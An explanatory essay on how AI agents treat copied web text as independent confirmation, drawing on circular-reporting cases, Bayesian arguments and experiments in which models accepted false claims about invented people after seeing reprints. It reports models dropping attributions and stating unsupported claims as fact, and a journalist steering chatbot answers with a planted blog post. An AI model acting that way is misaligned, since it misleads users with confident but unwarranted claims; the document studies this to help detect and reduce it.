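# Self-reinforcing information bias in AI agents that treat web content as fact

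## How web text reaches an AI agent and becomes a stated fact

An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps. Before it answers, it may search the web, read pages, keep notes and exchange messages with other agents. Much of what it works from is published text, and a good deal of that text repeats other published text. Self-reinforcing information bias is an agent's tendency to give a claim more weight because it appears in many places, whether or not those places have independent evidence for it, and then to write the claim again where another person or agent may find it.

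In a hypothetical case, a blogger writes that a friend heard the maker of an electric kettle, the K2, had pulled it from shops because the lid seal leaches lead. Nobody has tested a seal. A gadget site turns the post into a short news item and omits that the claim came from a friend. Two other sites reprint the item, and a shopping guide adds the K2 to its list of kettles to avoid. A month later, a K2 owner asks an agent whether the kettle is safe to use. The agent searches, opens all five pages, and answers that the manufacturer withdrew the K2 because its seal leaches lead, and that several sources confirm it.

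Each of those five pages is a *report*, meaning a page, article or message that states a claim. The friend's hearsay is their *origin*. The four later pages are *copies*, because their writers repeated an earlier report without gathering new information. The agent found an *apparent consensus*, which is agreement that looks like independent confirmation but comes from a shared origin.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), a study of how language models handle duplicated news, uses "copy" in the same way, to cover verbatim reprints, versions with the credit or some lines removed, and complete rewrites. It also distinguishes four things that are easily confused: how alike two texts look, whether one derives from the other, whether their writers gathered information separately, and whether the claim is true. Two reporters at the same trial can file nearly identical sentences, while a thorough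 rewrite may share almost no phrases with its source. Separate outlets can also agree on a falsehood without copying each other's text, which the study calls collusion.

In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the journalist Thomas Germain describes following up a tip that people were steering the answers of ChatGPT and Google's AI tools by publishing posts on their own websites. Germain put an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on a personal site with little traffic, citing the results of an invented contest in South Dakota. The experiment worked, and unlike the imaginary kettle example, the account involves no chain of reprints.

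### Three routes from the web to an answer

Training is the slowest route, because a blog post published today can affect only models that developers train after today. Developers train a language model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and the model can later output a claim from that text without retrieving a page. This process usually loses the claim's *provenance*, the record of where a report came from and which earlier reports its writer used.

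Retrieval is much faster. Software fetches documents, usually by search, and places them in the model's prompt before it answers, so a page published in the morning can shape an answer that afternoon. Some provenance survives, since the model can usually see the site's name and perhaps a date. But the agent can only identify the publisher from the site's name, not any source the writer copied.

The remaining route is through notes and messages. An agent on a long task saves summaries and reads them back hours later, and agents in a team send each other findings. If an agent saves "K2 withdrawn, lead in seal" without a link, whoever reads it next has less information to judge the claim by than the original blog's readers had. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), which studies how models combine several reports into one judgement, lists designs meant to deal with shared sources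 in memory, retrieval and message passing. Some keep only one report from each group of related reports. Others diversify search results, screen what enters shared memory, or limit how often agents pass on the same message.

A claim can arrive by all of these routes at once. The model may carry a trace of the kettle story from training, find the five pages by search, and then read its own note about them, and each encounter can be mistaken for confirmation of the others. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) treats a model's agreement with a user's suggested answer as some evidence for that answer only if the model would have given it anyway. The same applies to a retrieved passage, and researchers can check by removing the suggestion or passage and seeing whether the answer changes. However, a model that gives the same answer without the passage may have met a copy of it in training, in which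 case the answer doesn't depend on the retrieved passage but still depends on the same original source.

Asking a model where it got an answer is a weaker check than it sounds. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) describes experiments in which a model answered a question with a document in its prompt. Researchers then altered parts of the internal state the model had stored along the way, before asking whether the answer came from the document or from what the model already knew. Changing or deleting the document after the answer did not change the model's reply, which depended on traces left from producing the answer. When a user asks "where did you get that?", the model may therefore not go back and look at the page.

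### What it means to treat a claim as fact

An agent *endorses* a claim when it states the claim as true, rather than attributing it to someone or rejecting it. Endorsement is not wrong in itself, and an agent can say that Paris is the capital of France without citing a source. Treating a claim as fact, in the problematic sense, means endorsing it without the attribution and doubt that the source or the evidence warranted.

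Take three sentences an agent could write about the kettle:

- "One website says the K2's seal leaches lead."
- "Many websites say the K2's seal leaches lead."
- "The K2's seal leaches lead."

The sentence about one website is true as long as the blog post exists. The sentence about many websites is also true, but most readers will mistake the number of pages for the amount of evidence. Nobody in the example has any grounds for the bare sentence, which makes a claim about lead itself. To report the number of pages honestly, an agent would have to write something like "five websites say so, and all of them go back to one blogger's friend".

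In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) found that language models dropped attributions in a newsroom-style task. They gave ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM up to 300 documents on the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States, asked questions ranging from broad to very specific, and checked the answers sentence by sentence. Twelve of the 40 answers contained at least one unsupported statement. The tools seldom invented names or numbers. More often they added confident claims about a document's purpose or blurred who had said what. A senator's opinion at a hearing became a plain statement about the dangers of TikTok. Sometimes a hedge such as "is seen as" survived, but the answer omitted who held the view. Hagar and colleagues call this attribution drift.

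The 30% is a poor guide to how often current agents make this error, because one person did all the coding, on one topic, with tools from the summer of 2025. The kind of error matters more here than the rate. It occurred with a claim from only one senator, so it doesn't require repetition. Losing a claim's attribution is therefore a different fault from being swayed by how many sources repeat the claim, and an agent could have either without the other.

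### The argument in six premises

The case for a self-reinforcing bias is a chain:

1. Many reports of a claim descend from few origins.
2. Agents take the number of reports as support for the claim.
3. Agents then state the claim without attribution.
4. The text they write becomes reading matter for people and for other models.
5. When that text returns as a source, it strengthens the claim.
6. Other agents take the claim over.

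Agreement between *independent reports*, whose errors are unrelated given whether the claim is true, is evidence for the claim. Counting reports is therefore reasonable, but it misleads when the reports are copies. *Recirculation* is the return of AI-written text as input to later AI writing or answering. It can make a single claim seem more credible without any new training, unlike model collapse, which is the degradation of models trained on other models' output.

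Each of these premises can fail without the others, and the effect depends on which one fails. If agents recognise copies and discount them, a thousand reprints of the kettle story do no more harm than the original blog post. If agents are swayed by the reprints but keep the attribution, the kettle's owner at least learns that the story comes from a blog and can decide how far to trust it. If the answer disappears when the owner closes the window, the agent has misled one person and there is no loop. If a single page is enough to persuade an agent, as in Germain's experiment, copying plays no part at the start, but the answer can still end up on a web page that agents later read. Evidence for one premise does little to support the next. For example, an experiment showing that models count copies does not show that anyone publishes what the models write.

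Three better-known faults of language models resemble this one. Hallucination, which Hagar and colleagues define as producing plausible but unsupported statements, goes beyond the sources, whereas the agent in the kettle story repeats its sources faithfully. Sycophancy means agreeing with a claim because the user made it, and the kettle's owner only asked a question. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a page and the model follows them, but the kettle pages contain only an assertion.

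These categories overlap somewhat. Hagar and colleagues, for example, classify attribution drift as hallucination, even though the claim itself appears in the document. Some experimental evidence supports the distinction between sycophancy and trust in sources. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) compares two short notes endorsing the same wrong answer, one crediting a "verified source" and one written as a user claiming to be an expert. The source note caused more wrong answers in the models for which the study shows the comparison. In seven of the eight models tested, it overturned between 45% and 88% of the trivia answers that the model had otherwise got right. Training a model to disagree with its user may therefore do little to reduce its trust in web pages. The notes were single sentences attached to quiz questions, so it is less clear how far the result applies to an agent reading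 whole articles.

### Circular reporting among people

People made this mistake long before language models existed. Journalists and intelligence officers call it circular reporting when information seems to come from several independent sources but comes from only one.

The best-known example is the claim that Iraq was buying uranium from Niger. According to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*, the CIA issued a report on 15 October 2001 that Niger had agreed to ship several tons of uranium to Iraq, followed by a second with more details on 5 February 2002 and a third in March. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency had meanwhile issued its own paper, with the claim that Niger had "signed an agreement to sell 500 tons of uranium a year" in its title. The WMD Commission, which after the invasion examined American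 intelligence on Iraq's weapons, found that the passage about Niger in the official estimate of October 2002 was based mainly on three reports from one foreign intelligence service, which were themselves based on forged documents.

In the Los Angeles Times' *Niger Uranium Rumors Wouldn't Die*, an American intelligence official calls the repeated reports of a uranium sale to Iraq "the same bad information coming in different doors". Some of the apparent confirmation was subtler than repetition. Analysts noticed that the text of the alleged contract matched earlier intelligence about a 1999 trip to Niger by Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican. *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, from the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, the IAEA, records that Iraq later acknowledged an official's visit to Niger in February of that year. The match was therefore good evidence of a trip but no evidence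 of a sale. The CIA later sent the former ambassador Joseph Wilson to Niger to investigate a deal whose details also appear to have come from the forged contract. Wilson judged a sale highly unlikely, but the claim continued to circulate.

In his January 2003 State of the Union address, President Bush said the British government "has learned" of Iraq's attempts to get uranium from Africa. Paul Pillar, a former CIA officer, told the Los Angeles Times that the White House named the British because the CIA would not vouch for the claim. Bush's wording named a source but conveyed no doubt, because "has learned" implies that the claim is true.

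The forgery was fairly easy to expose. Jacques Baute of the IAEA ran a web search on a detail in one letter, dated 2000, and found that the letter cited Niger's 1965 constitution, although Niger had changed its constitution in 1999. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that the documents were "in fact not authentic". The CIA recalled its three reports in early April, during the invasion.

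It is still disputed how much of the evidence came from the forged papers. According to a US Senate report quoted by Talking Points Memo, a news site, Washington learned in March 2003 that the initial French assessment rested on the same documents. This is hard to reconcile with a former French intelligence official's statement to the Los Angeles Times that the French had spotted the papers as fakes in 2002. British officials maintained that they had more than one source and had not seen the forgeries until March 2003, and a British parliamentary report found their analysis credible. At least one later American report, of uranium barrels in a warehouse in Benin, started with a phone call from a businessman, but an American attaché who went to look saw what appeared to be bales of cotton.

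In the same intelligence effort, a claim lost its caveats as it reached more senior officials. An Iraqi engineer, code-named Curveball, told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq had mobile biological weapons plants, and American military intelligence distributed almost 100 reports from him. The WMD Commission quotes the wording at each stage. A December 2000 paper cited "credible reporting from a single source" and added that its writers could not confirm it. By September 2002, the director of central intelligence told senators "we know". Three other informants had seemed to support the story in the meantime, but one later recanted and another was an acknowledged fabricator. Analysts kept using the fabricator's information because nobody had recalled the original report.

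The Niger forgery arrived through many channels, but a false claim can also return to the site where it began, as one did on Wikipedia in 2009. On 8 February, the evening before Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg officially became a German minister, an anonymous user added "Wilhelm" to the ten or so given names in his Wikipedia entry. The Local's *Wikipedia prankster dupes German media* reports that the user wanted to see whether anyone would notice, and that scores of news outlets used the name without checking it. Slashdot's *False Fact On Wikipedia Proves Itself* lists Bild, Süddeutsche Zeitung and the website of Der Spiegel among them. A Wikipedia editor removed the name and asked for proof. Somebody supplied an article on Der Spiegel's site that quoted Guttenberg giving his full name, including "Wilhelm", but its writer had apparently looked the name up on Wikipedia. The false name went back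 in with a reputable citation, and editors later corrected the entry again, according to Techdirt's *Wikipedia's Circular Logic Pops Up Again* (2009).

Wikipedia's request for a source was meant to guard against pranks like this one, but it made the error look better supported. A citation showed that a respectable outlet had printed the name, but not where the outlet had got it.

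## When agreement between sources counts as evidence

Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how strongly agreement supports a claim. If a website confirms 70% of true claims and mistakenly confirms 30% of false ones, its confirmation is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, times as likely when a claim is true as when it is false. The reader multiplies the claim's initial odds by this ratio. For a claim that is initially as likely to be true as false, the odds rise from 1 to 1 to about 2.33 to 1, which is a probability of 70%.

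Now suppose another site with the same record confirms the claim. If the two sites' mistakes are unrelated, the reader multiplies by 2.33 again and gets odds of 5.44 to 1, or about 84.5%. But if the new site reprints everything the original site publishes, its page would have appeared whether the claim was true or false, so the ratio for that page is 1 and the probability stays at 70%.

The difference grows with every page:

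| Confirming reports | Probability if all are independent | Probability if all but one are copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 84.5% | 70% |
| 5 | 98.6% | 70% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 70% |

Suppose the blog in the kettle story is right 70% of the time, which is generous. A reader who starts undecided and counts the five kettle pages separately ends up 98.6% sure, even though all five rest on the word of one blogger's friend. Starting out sceptical doesn't help much. If the reader gives the claim a 1% chance of being true, one report should raise that to 2.3%, but ten copies mistaken for independent reports raise it to 98%.

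### Why the reports alone cannot settle the matter

These calculations assume that the reader knows which pages are copies. An agent often doesn't know, and *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that no method can always identify the copies from the reports alone.

Let Θ be the unknown fact, R the reports a reader already has and Z a new report. Bara defines Z as adding nothing if I(Θ; Z | R) = 0, where I is mutual information, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Bara calls such a report an epistemic Sybil extension, after the Sybil attack in computer security, in which one participant poses as many. The definition doesn't depend on wording, authorship or motive, so a thorough and well-meant rewrite can qualify. Whether a report qualifies also depends on what the reader has already seen, so a reprint is new information to someone who never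 saw the original.

The proof needs only two reports that both confirm the claim, each of which the reader knows is right 70% of the time. The correct probability is 70% if one report is a copy of the other and 84.5% if they are independent. The reports look the same in both situations, so any rule that uses only the reports has to give the same answer. The correct answers are about 14.5 percentage points apart, so the rule's answer must be off by at least half that in one of the situations. This unavoidable error is about 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing the answer at random doesn't avoid it, because the expected error is still at least that large in one of the two situations. For reports that are right with probability p, the minimum error is p(1 − p)(2p − 1) / (2[p² + (1 − p)²]).

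The error is larger for longer lists. With ten matching reports, the correct answer is 70% or 99.98%, so any single answer must be wrong by about 15 points or more in one of the two cases.

This result concerns guarantees, so a reader can still make a good guess. A reader who knows that half of all such matching pairs are copies should answer about 77%, midway between 70% and 84.5%. That answer is too high for every copied pair and too low for every independent one, but right on average over many pairs. Such a guess requires information from outside the reports, such as how common copying is on a given kind of site. Bara also accepts that similar wording can be a useful clue to shared ancestry, though it can't be a reliable test in every case.

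### How much many readers can learn from one origin

Treating every group of related reports as a single report would also be a mistake. If five people report on the same laboratory test of a kettle seal, one may catch a decimal point that another missed. Comparing their reports can give a more accurate picture of what the laboratory found, but it can't correct an error the laboratory made.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, examine agreement on yes-or-no questions. They start from Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that if jurors are each right more than half the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. Dietrich and List object that real jurors all hear the same evidence, which can mislead all of them. For example, the wind may have blown an innocent person's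 hair to the crime scene. If an observer knows that the defendant is guilty and sees ten jurors vote "not guilty", the observer should expect the eleventh to do the same, because the evidence must be misleading. Under Condorcet's assumptions, those ten votes would not help the observer predict the next one.

In their model, adding jurors only improves how well the jury interprets the evidence, so as the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the chance that the evidence points the right way. If the evidence points the wrong way in one case out of ten, and guilt and innocence were equally likely at the start, even a unanimous verdict justifies at most 90% confidence. A court that required 95% could never convict on that basis, however many jurors it had.

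Bara's model covers numerical estimates and shows how quickly the benefit runs out. Each report contains an error from the origin, with variance σ², and an error by the reader, with variance ν². If the readers' errors are unrelated, the average of m reports has an error variance of σ² + ν²/m. More readers shrink the ν²/m part towards zero and leave σ² where it was. The same result can be written as an effective number of independent reports:

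m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

Here ρ is σ²/(σ² + ν²), the share of each report's error variance that comes from the origin. The reports count as one when ρ is 1, because they are exact copies, and count in full when ρ is 0. For 32 reports and a ρ of 0.33, the denominator is 11.23 and the effective number is about 2.85. Adding more reports could not raise it above 1/ρ, which is about 3.

The formula is an old one from survey sampling and is exact only for bell-shaped errors of equal size and equal correlation. Web pages about kettles don't meet these conditions. The general pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers, because averaging can't remove an error that every report shares.

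Readers can share errors too. If 32 agents all run on one language model, they may misread the same sentence in the same way, and that part of the reading error doesn't average out either. Bara writes γ for the correlation between the readers' errors. Adding readers then can't bring the error variance below σ² + γν², whereas the limit would be σ² if their errors were uncorrelated. Giving the agents different names or prompts doesn't remove an error they all make.

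Summaries, translations and critiques of a document can't together contain more information about a fact than the document did, provided they draw on nothing else. But a language model that paraphrases a page may correct it using what it learned in training, in which case the paraphrase has a second, unrecorded source.

### Bara's experiments with language-model agents

Bara tested these predictions with more than 20,000 calls to a small model in Anthropic's Haiku class. Each call gave the model a short memo about a fictional company's quarterly revenue. The memo stated one business segment's revenue outright, a second's as a percentage of the first's, and the third's as growth over the previous quarter. The model had to work out the total.

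For each company, Bara drew a true revenue figure, usually between 400 and 600, and wrote the memo around a figure that was typically off by about 50. Even a perfect reader of one memo would therefore typically be off by about that much. Because the companies were fictional, the model couldn't have learned the answer in training. As a check, Bara asked it to guess revenue from the company's name alone, and the guesses were far worse than always answering with the average.

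The model wrote the reports, but statistical formulas combined them. One formula treated every report as independent, while another accounted for which reports came from the same memo. Each produced a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time.

With one memo and one report, the range from the independence formula contained the truth in 94.0% of 300 cases. With 32 reports on the same memo, it did so in only 26.3%. The extra reports hardly improved the estimates, but the formula narrowed the range as if each report were new evidence. With the formula that tracked memos, the figure stayed between 85.0% and 94.0%.

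Bara then held the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of memos. When all 16 reports came from one memo, the independence formula's range contained the truth 40.0% of the time. When each report had its own memo, the range contained the truth 92.7% of the time, the same as for the formula that tracked memos. The low percentage in the first case therefore came from treating related reports as unrelated, not from the number of reports.

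Even with the formula that tracked memos, the ranges contained the truth less than 95% of the time, because the model's reading errors were strongly correlated. Bara estimated the correlation at 0.719. Averaging 32 reports instead of using one reduced the error variance by only 18%, compared with roughly two thirds if the reading errors had been independent. With a correction for this correlation, the ranges contained the truth between 94.0% and 95.3% of the time. Bara decided to test the correction only after seeing the simpler formula fail, which is a reason for some caution, but estimated the correlation on a separate set of 100 companies. Putting Bara's estimates into the formula for the effective number of reports raises ρ from 0.33 to about 0.81, which makes the 32 reports equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

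Some of the reading error came from the model's poor arithmetic, and a stronger model would presumably make fewer mistakes. Its reports would be more accurate but also closer to exact copies of the memo's figure, so there would be even less reason to count them separately.

The experiments don't show whether language models combine reports in the same careless way, because the overconfidence comes from a formula that Bara chose. Testing that would require showing copied reports to the models themselves.

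A further experiment tested whether software could tell from wording that reports shared a source. In 200 cases, Bara took four reports that came either from one memo or from four. A program replaced the explanation in each report with stock text, either similar or varied in style, and left the estimate unchanged. Deduplication software then grouped the reports by the similarity of their explanations and counted each group as one source. Switching between similar and varied styles changed the average number of groups by 1.425, while going from one memo to four changed it by 0.040, which is indistinguishable from zero. When reports on a single memo had varied wording, the software counted them as separate evidence, and its ranges contained the true value 12.5 percentage points less often than with similar wording.

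At every similarity threshold, the software either split at least 84.6% of the pairs that came from the same memo but were worded differently, or merged at least 84.6% of the pairs that came from different memos but were worded similarly.

The experiment shows that such software can fail badly, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens. Bara's program chose the stock text without regard to the memo, so the text contained no trace of its origin. Reprints on the real web often keep whole sentences from the original, which makes similarity a better clue. Bara describes the design as a deliberately artificial stress test.

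### Newspapers, gurus and weather forecasters

Philosophers have argued about the same problem in people rather than web pages. In his *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein considers someone who checks their memory of a timetable by calling up a mental image of it. He replies that justification means appealing to something independent. *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* summarises his comparison as buying several copies of the same newspaper to confirm a headline. Wittgenstein was arguing against the idea of a private language, whose words refer to sensations that only the speaker can know, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* explains, but the newspaper comparison is useful well beyond that argument.

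Another copy of the same newspaper has some value as evidence, because it can show that a mark on the first copy is a smudge and not part of the text. In Bara's terms, it reduces the reader's error but not the origin's error. It helps establish what the newspaper printed, but not whether the newspaper was right.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson should choose between rival experts, and whether to side with the larger group. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Learning that the guru accepts a claim may be evidence for it. Learning that a follower accepts it too changes the odds only by this ratio:

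P(follower believes it | guru believes it, and it is true) / P(follower believes it | guru believes it, and it is false)

A blind follower agrees with the guru whether the claim is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds that the claim is true stay the same. The ratio is also 1 for someone who repeats only 80% or 40% of what the guru says, with no regard to whether it is true. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. A follower's agreement counts as evidence only if the follower was more likely to agree with a true claim than a false one. That can happen when the follower has separate evidence, as another eyewitness would, or when the follower examines the guru's reasons and might have rejected them.

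The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may assume that sources are independent until they have some reason to doubt it. Goldman answered that people who work in the same field very often share some influence, even if they have never influenced each other, so independence is a poor default assumption. His point applies at least as strongly to news sites.

In *When experts disagree* (2006), David Coady rejects Goldman's principle that dependent opinions add nothing. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, describe his example of people who believe a weather forecast only because a particular forecaster made it. These people may know nothing about weather and still be good judges of forecasters. If so, their agreement is evidence that this forecaster is worth believing.

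Coady has a point that repetition can add evidence, but the amount it can add is limited. Suppose half of all forecasters are right 90% of the time and the other half are guessing, so that a forecast from an unknown forecaster is right 70% of the time. If a neighbour repeats the forecast, and the listener knows that this neighbour follows only the good forecasters, the probability rises to 90%. That is more than the 84.5% it would reach if a second, independent forecaster from the same group agreed. But a thousand more neighbours with the same knowledge would leave it at 90%, because their agreement can only show that the forecaster is a good one, and good forecasters are still wrong 10% of the time.

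The calculation also fits Goldman's formula. The neighbour is more likely to repeat a true forecast than a false one, because true forecasts come more often from good forecasters. Coady's objection therefore counts more against the claim that followers add nothing than against the rule for working out how much they add.

In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett reaches a similar position in reply to Jennifer Lackey, another critic of the principle. Lackey argued in 2013 that a person who relies entirely on someone else still adds support if they have sensibly judged that source to be reliable. Barnett says this depends on whether an outsider could have predicted the agreement. Suppose a student, Chad, judges Beth to be good at logic and copies her exam answer. The copy gives the outsider some further support for the answer if it reveals that Chad trusts Beth, but none if the outsider already knew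 that he did. Chad's good opinion of Beth would have counted just as much if he had been ill and missed the exam.

A reprint's value as evidence therefore depends on why the site reprinted the story. Coady is optimistic about rumours because people prefer to pass on what they find plausible, so a rumour that has travelled far has passed many small checks. Alexandra (2014), in *What to Believe Now*, a review of Coady's book of the same name, points out that people often find a claim plausible because it fits what their group already believes. Medieval Europe's blood libels against Jews spread widely for that reason. Alexandra grants that Coady's account fits many workplaces, where researchers have found that rumours tend to be accurate and to become more so as they circulate. Colleagues care whether the rumour is true, some of them know the facts, and they learn whom to trust. A gadget site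 that reprints a story about lead in kettles to attract visitors is under little of that pressure to be accurate, and a frightening false story may attract more visitors than a dull true one.

### Three hard cases

Suppose the original outlet is right 70% of the time, and an editor elsewhere checks its stories before reprinting them, passing every true one and rejecting half of the false ones. A reprint is then twice as likely if the story is true, so seeing one raises the odds that the story is true from 2.33:1 to 4.67:1, a probability of 82.4%. That makes the reprint nearly as good as a fully independent report. Even a word-for-word reprint adds evidence here, because the editor gathered new information by checking the story.

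Both sides of the philosophical dispute can accept this result. Goldman allows for followers who examine the reasons they hear, and Barnett discusses a student who has a 50% chance of catching a mistake before copying an answer. Barnett adds that a student who double-checks but never changes anything contributes nothing. What the editor checks also matters. Comparing the quotations with the original article adds no evidence that the article is true. Telephoning the manufacturer does add evidence, though ten editors who call the same press officer mostly have just that one person's word. A reader who sees only the finished pages may be unable to distinguish these cases, which is the problem in Bara's proof.

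Most scientists learned most of what they know from the same textbooks. Strictly discounting their agreement because of this shared origin would mean counting a thousand chemists as one source, which seems absurd.

Barnett gives an example in which millions of people agreeing counts for no more than one person's judgment. One person judges a chick's sex by its head movements, and millions judge it by its walk. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If the one person says the chick is female and the millions say it is male, an onlooker should think the two equally likely, because the millions contribute only one result from one method. None of them copied anyone, and some may have discovered the method for themselves. Sources can therefore be dependent even when a record of who copied whom would show no link between them.

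Unlike these observers, chemists run experiments that could contradict the book, and they have something to gain by showing that a colleague is wrong. Goldman accepts that a layperson may therefore presume that scientists are partly independent of one another. Coady adds that even scientists who defer to others are good judges of whom to defer to. According to Alexandra, Coady applies this to climate change, arguing that the agreement of most climate scientists would be a strong reason for belief even if many of them relied on a few colleagues' work. That seems right, but the limit in the forecaster example still applies. Deference can show that those few colleagues are competent, but finding out whether they made a mistake requires further research.

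Many true claims have a single origin. Suppose one person sees an accident on an empty road, a hundred outlets report it, and nobody else will ever have evidence. An agent that ignores the ninety-nine repetitions still gives the story as much credence as the witness deserves, which can be a lot. A single report from a witness who is right 99% of the time justifies more confidence than five independent reports from sources that are right 70% of the time. A rule that every claim needs two independent sources would reject this story, and the Bayesian argument doesn't support such a rule.

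An agent also shouldn't treat the number of copies as evidence against the story, unless it has reason to think that false stories spread more readily than true ones. Treating independent reports as copies would make the agent underconfident. If it counted ten independent reports as one, it would be 70% sure of something it should be 99.98% sure of.

The lone witness and the kettle blogger are each a single source, but a reader should expect to find more corroboration for the blogger's story. Nobody expects a second witness on an empty road, but there should be a recall notice if a manufacturer withdraws a kettle from shops. Suppose an agent would find such a notice for nine out of ten real recalls and never for a false one. If it searches and finds no notice, the odds that the story is true are divided by ten, and the probability falls from 70% to about 19%, however many sites have reprinted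 the story.

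## Whether language models mistake copies for confirmations

People also mistake copies for confirmations. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) called this the illusion of consensus, a failure to tell true consensus from false. Enke and Zimmermann (2019) described it as correlation neglect, forming beliefs as though related reports were unrelated. A kettle owner who did this would count the five pages as five confirmations.

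Repetition can also persuade people who aren't counting sources. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people rate a statement as more accurate if they have encountered it before, whether or not it is true, which is known as the illusory truth effect. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) compares this effect with the behaviour of language models, and cites a 1992 experiment in which repetition outweighed the credibility of the source.

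The two habits produce similar behavior but need different remedies. Telling someone that five pages share one origin should correct a miscount, but it may not help if they believe the story because it sounds familiar. To tell the habits apart, experiments on language models have to vary the number of sources separately from the number of times a text appears, and only some do.

### How much of the news is copied

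Counting copies as confirmations would do little harm if copies were rare. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales looked for copies in a random sample of 200,000 English-language news articles from 6,877 outlets, published between 2017 and 2019. Their program split the first 2,000 characters of each article into overlapping five-word sequences. It linked two articles from different outlets if at least about 60% of their combined sequences appeared in both.

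The program linked 37,705 articles, or 18.9%, to a near-copy at another outlet. These articles formed 12,243 groups, of which 7,550 included only two outlets and 165 included between 11 and 50.

To find out why the texts matched, the researchers classified 150 of the linked pairs:

| Reason for the match | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same news-agency story, for example from Reuters or AP | 52 |
| Outlets with the same owner sharing content | 40 |
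| Other licensed content, such as columns | 22 |
| Same press release | 8 |
| One outlet republishing another's article | 1 |
| False match | 27 |

Agency stories, which most readers would think of as reprints, make up only about a third of these pairs. Sharing within a media group is nearly as common, and readers have little chance of spotting it unless they know who owns the two local papers.

All 27 false matches came from standard text such as login pages and paywall notices. The overall share stayed at 18.9% when the researchers deleted lines that occurred in 20 or more articles, which suggests that the false matches did not inflate it. Of the classified matches that remained, 97% were real. An AI assistant drafted the classifications. Two of the researchers then labelled 100 pairs without seeing the drafts, and agreed in every case on whether the texts were really related.

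The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the articles in the collection, and for many copies the matching article was missing. The program also depends on matching words. It found 92% of reprints that the researchers had edited as a newspaper might, by removing the agency credit and cutting the end. When three language models rewrote 200 articles each, it found none of the 600 rewrites. The sample ends in 2019, before anyone could produce such rewrites easily, so it is little help in estimating how much of today's web consists of them.

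The figure also doesn't measure the share of copies in an agent's search results. A story in 30 outlets has 30 chances to appear, so the share could be well above a fifth for a widely reprinted story and zero for one that only a single outlet published.

### Four models judge claims about invented people

Metales and colleagues then tested whether copies persuade language models. They wrote false claims about people who don't exist, so that the models couldn't know the answer from training, and attributed reports of each claim to invented news outlets. The models had to say whether the claim was true. Without a report, no model accepted more than 1% of the claims.

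The table gives the percentage of 80 false claims that each model accepted. For the last column, the model received a note that all the reports were reprints of the same wire story and counted as one source.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three different wordings | Three copies, labelled as one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6 | 71 | 34 | 74 |
| phi4 (14B) | 21 | 90 | 97 | 82 |
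| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 100 | 0 |

The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, as expected when they have only the reports to go on. The change from one column to the next therefore matters more here than whether the claims are false. Three copies of a report deserve the same confidence as one, but two extra copies changed Llama 3.2's answer from false to true for 52 of the 80 claims, and phi4's for 55. Neither model's answer ever changed from true to false. Telling the two models about the shared source made no significant difference.

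Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost every claim after a single report, so copies could hardly raise its acceptance rate. Copies do seem to sway Gemini 2.5 Pro, and rewording makes them more effective. When the model could answer "unsure" as well as true or false, it accepted 11% of the claims on one report, 59% on three identical copies and 100% on three differently worded reports. When it had to answer true or false, its acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76%, which is not statistically significant, but this apparent resistance is partly due to the forced choice.

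This combination is worrying because a model that discounts identical text but trusts varied text is easy to mislead. Reports in different words from different outlets may be independent, but nothing in the prompt showed that these were, and a language model can reword a report many times in seconds.

#### Outlet names and labels

The researchers varied the prompts to find out what the models were responding to. When all three copies came from the same outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims, compared with 71% when they came from three outlets, so it was apparently responding to the number of outlets. phi4 accepted 62%, between its results for one report and for three outlets, so both the number of outlets and the repetition mattered. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 61%, about the same as for one report.

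Attributing the three identical copies to Reuters, AP and BBC News lowered acceptance from 90% to 55% in phi4 and from 76% to 50% in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers suggest that identical text from three rival organisations may look suspicious. When the wordings differed, the names had no effect.

A false note saying that the copies were independent didn't significantly raise acceptance in any model. Notes that gave a reason for doubt had more effect, at least on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It accepted every claim that appeared in three different wordings, but only 36% when a note said the reports were rewrites of one story. Gemini 2.5 Flash still accepted 97% with that note.

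The format of the information also mattered. Instead of a note, some prompts had a table listing each outlet and the wire story its report came from. Acceptance fell to 42% in Llama 3.2 and 49% in Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though the table came with no instructions for using it. phi4 still accepted 88%.

#### Two odd results

Ten copies persuaded some models less often than three did. In Llama 3.2, acceptance fell from 71% with three copies to 55% with five and 44% with ten. In phi4, it fell from 90% to 78% and then 50% at the same counts. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no such drop.

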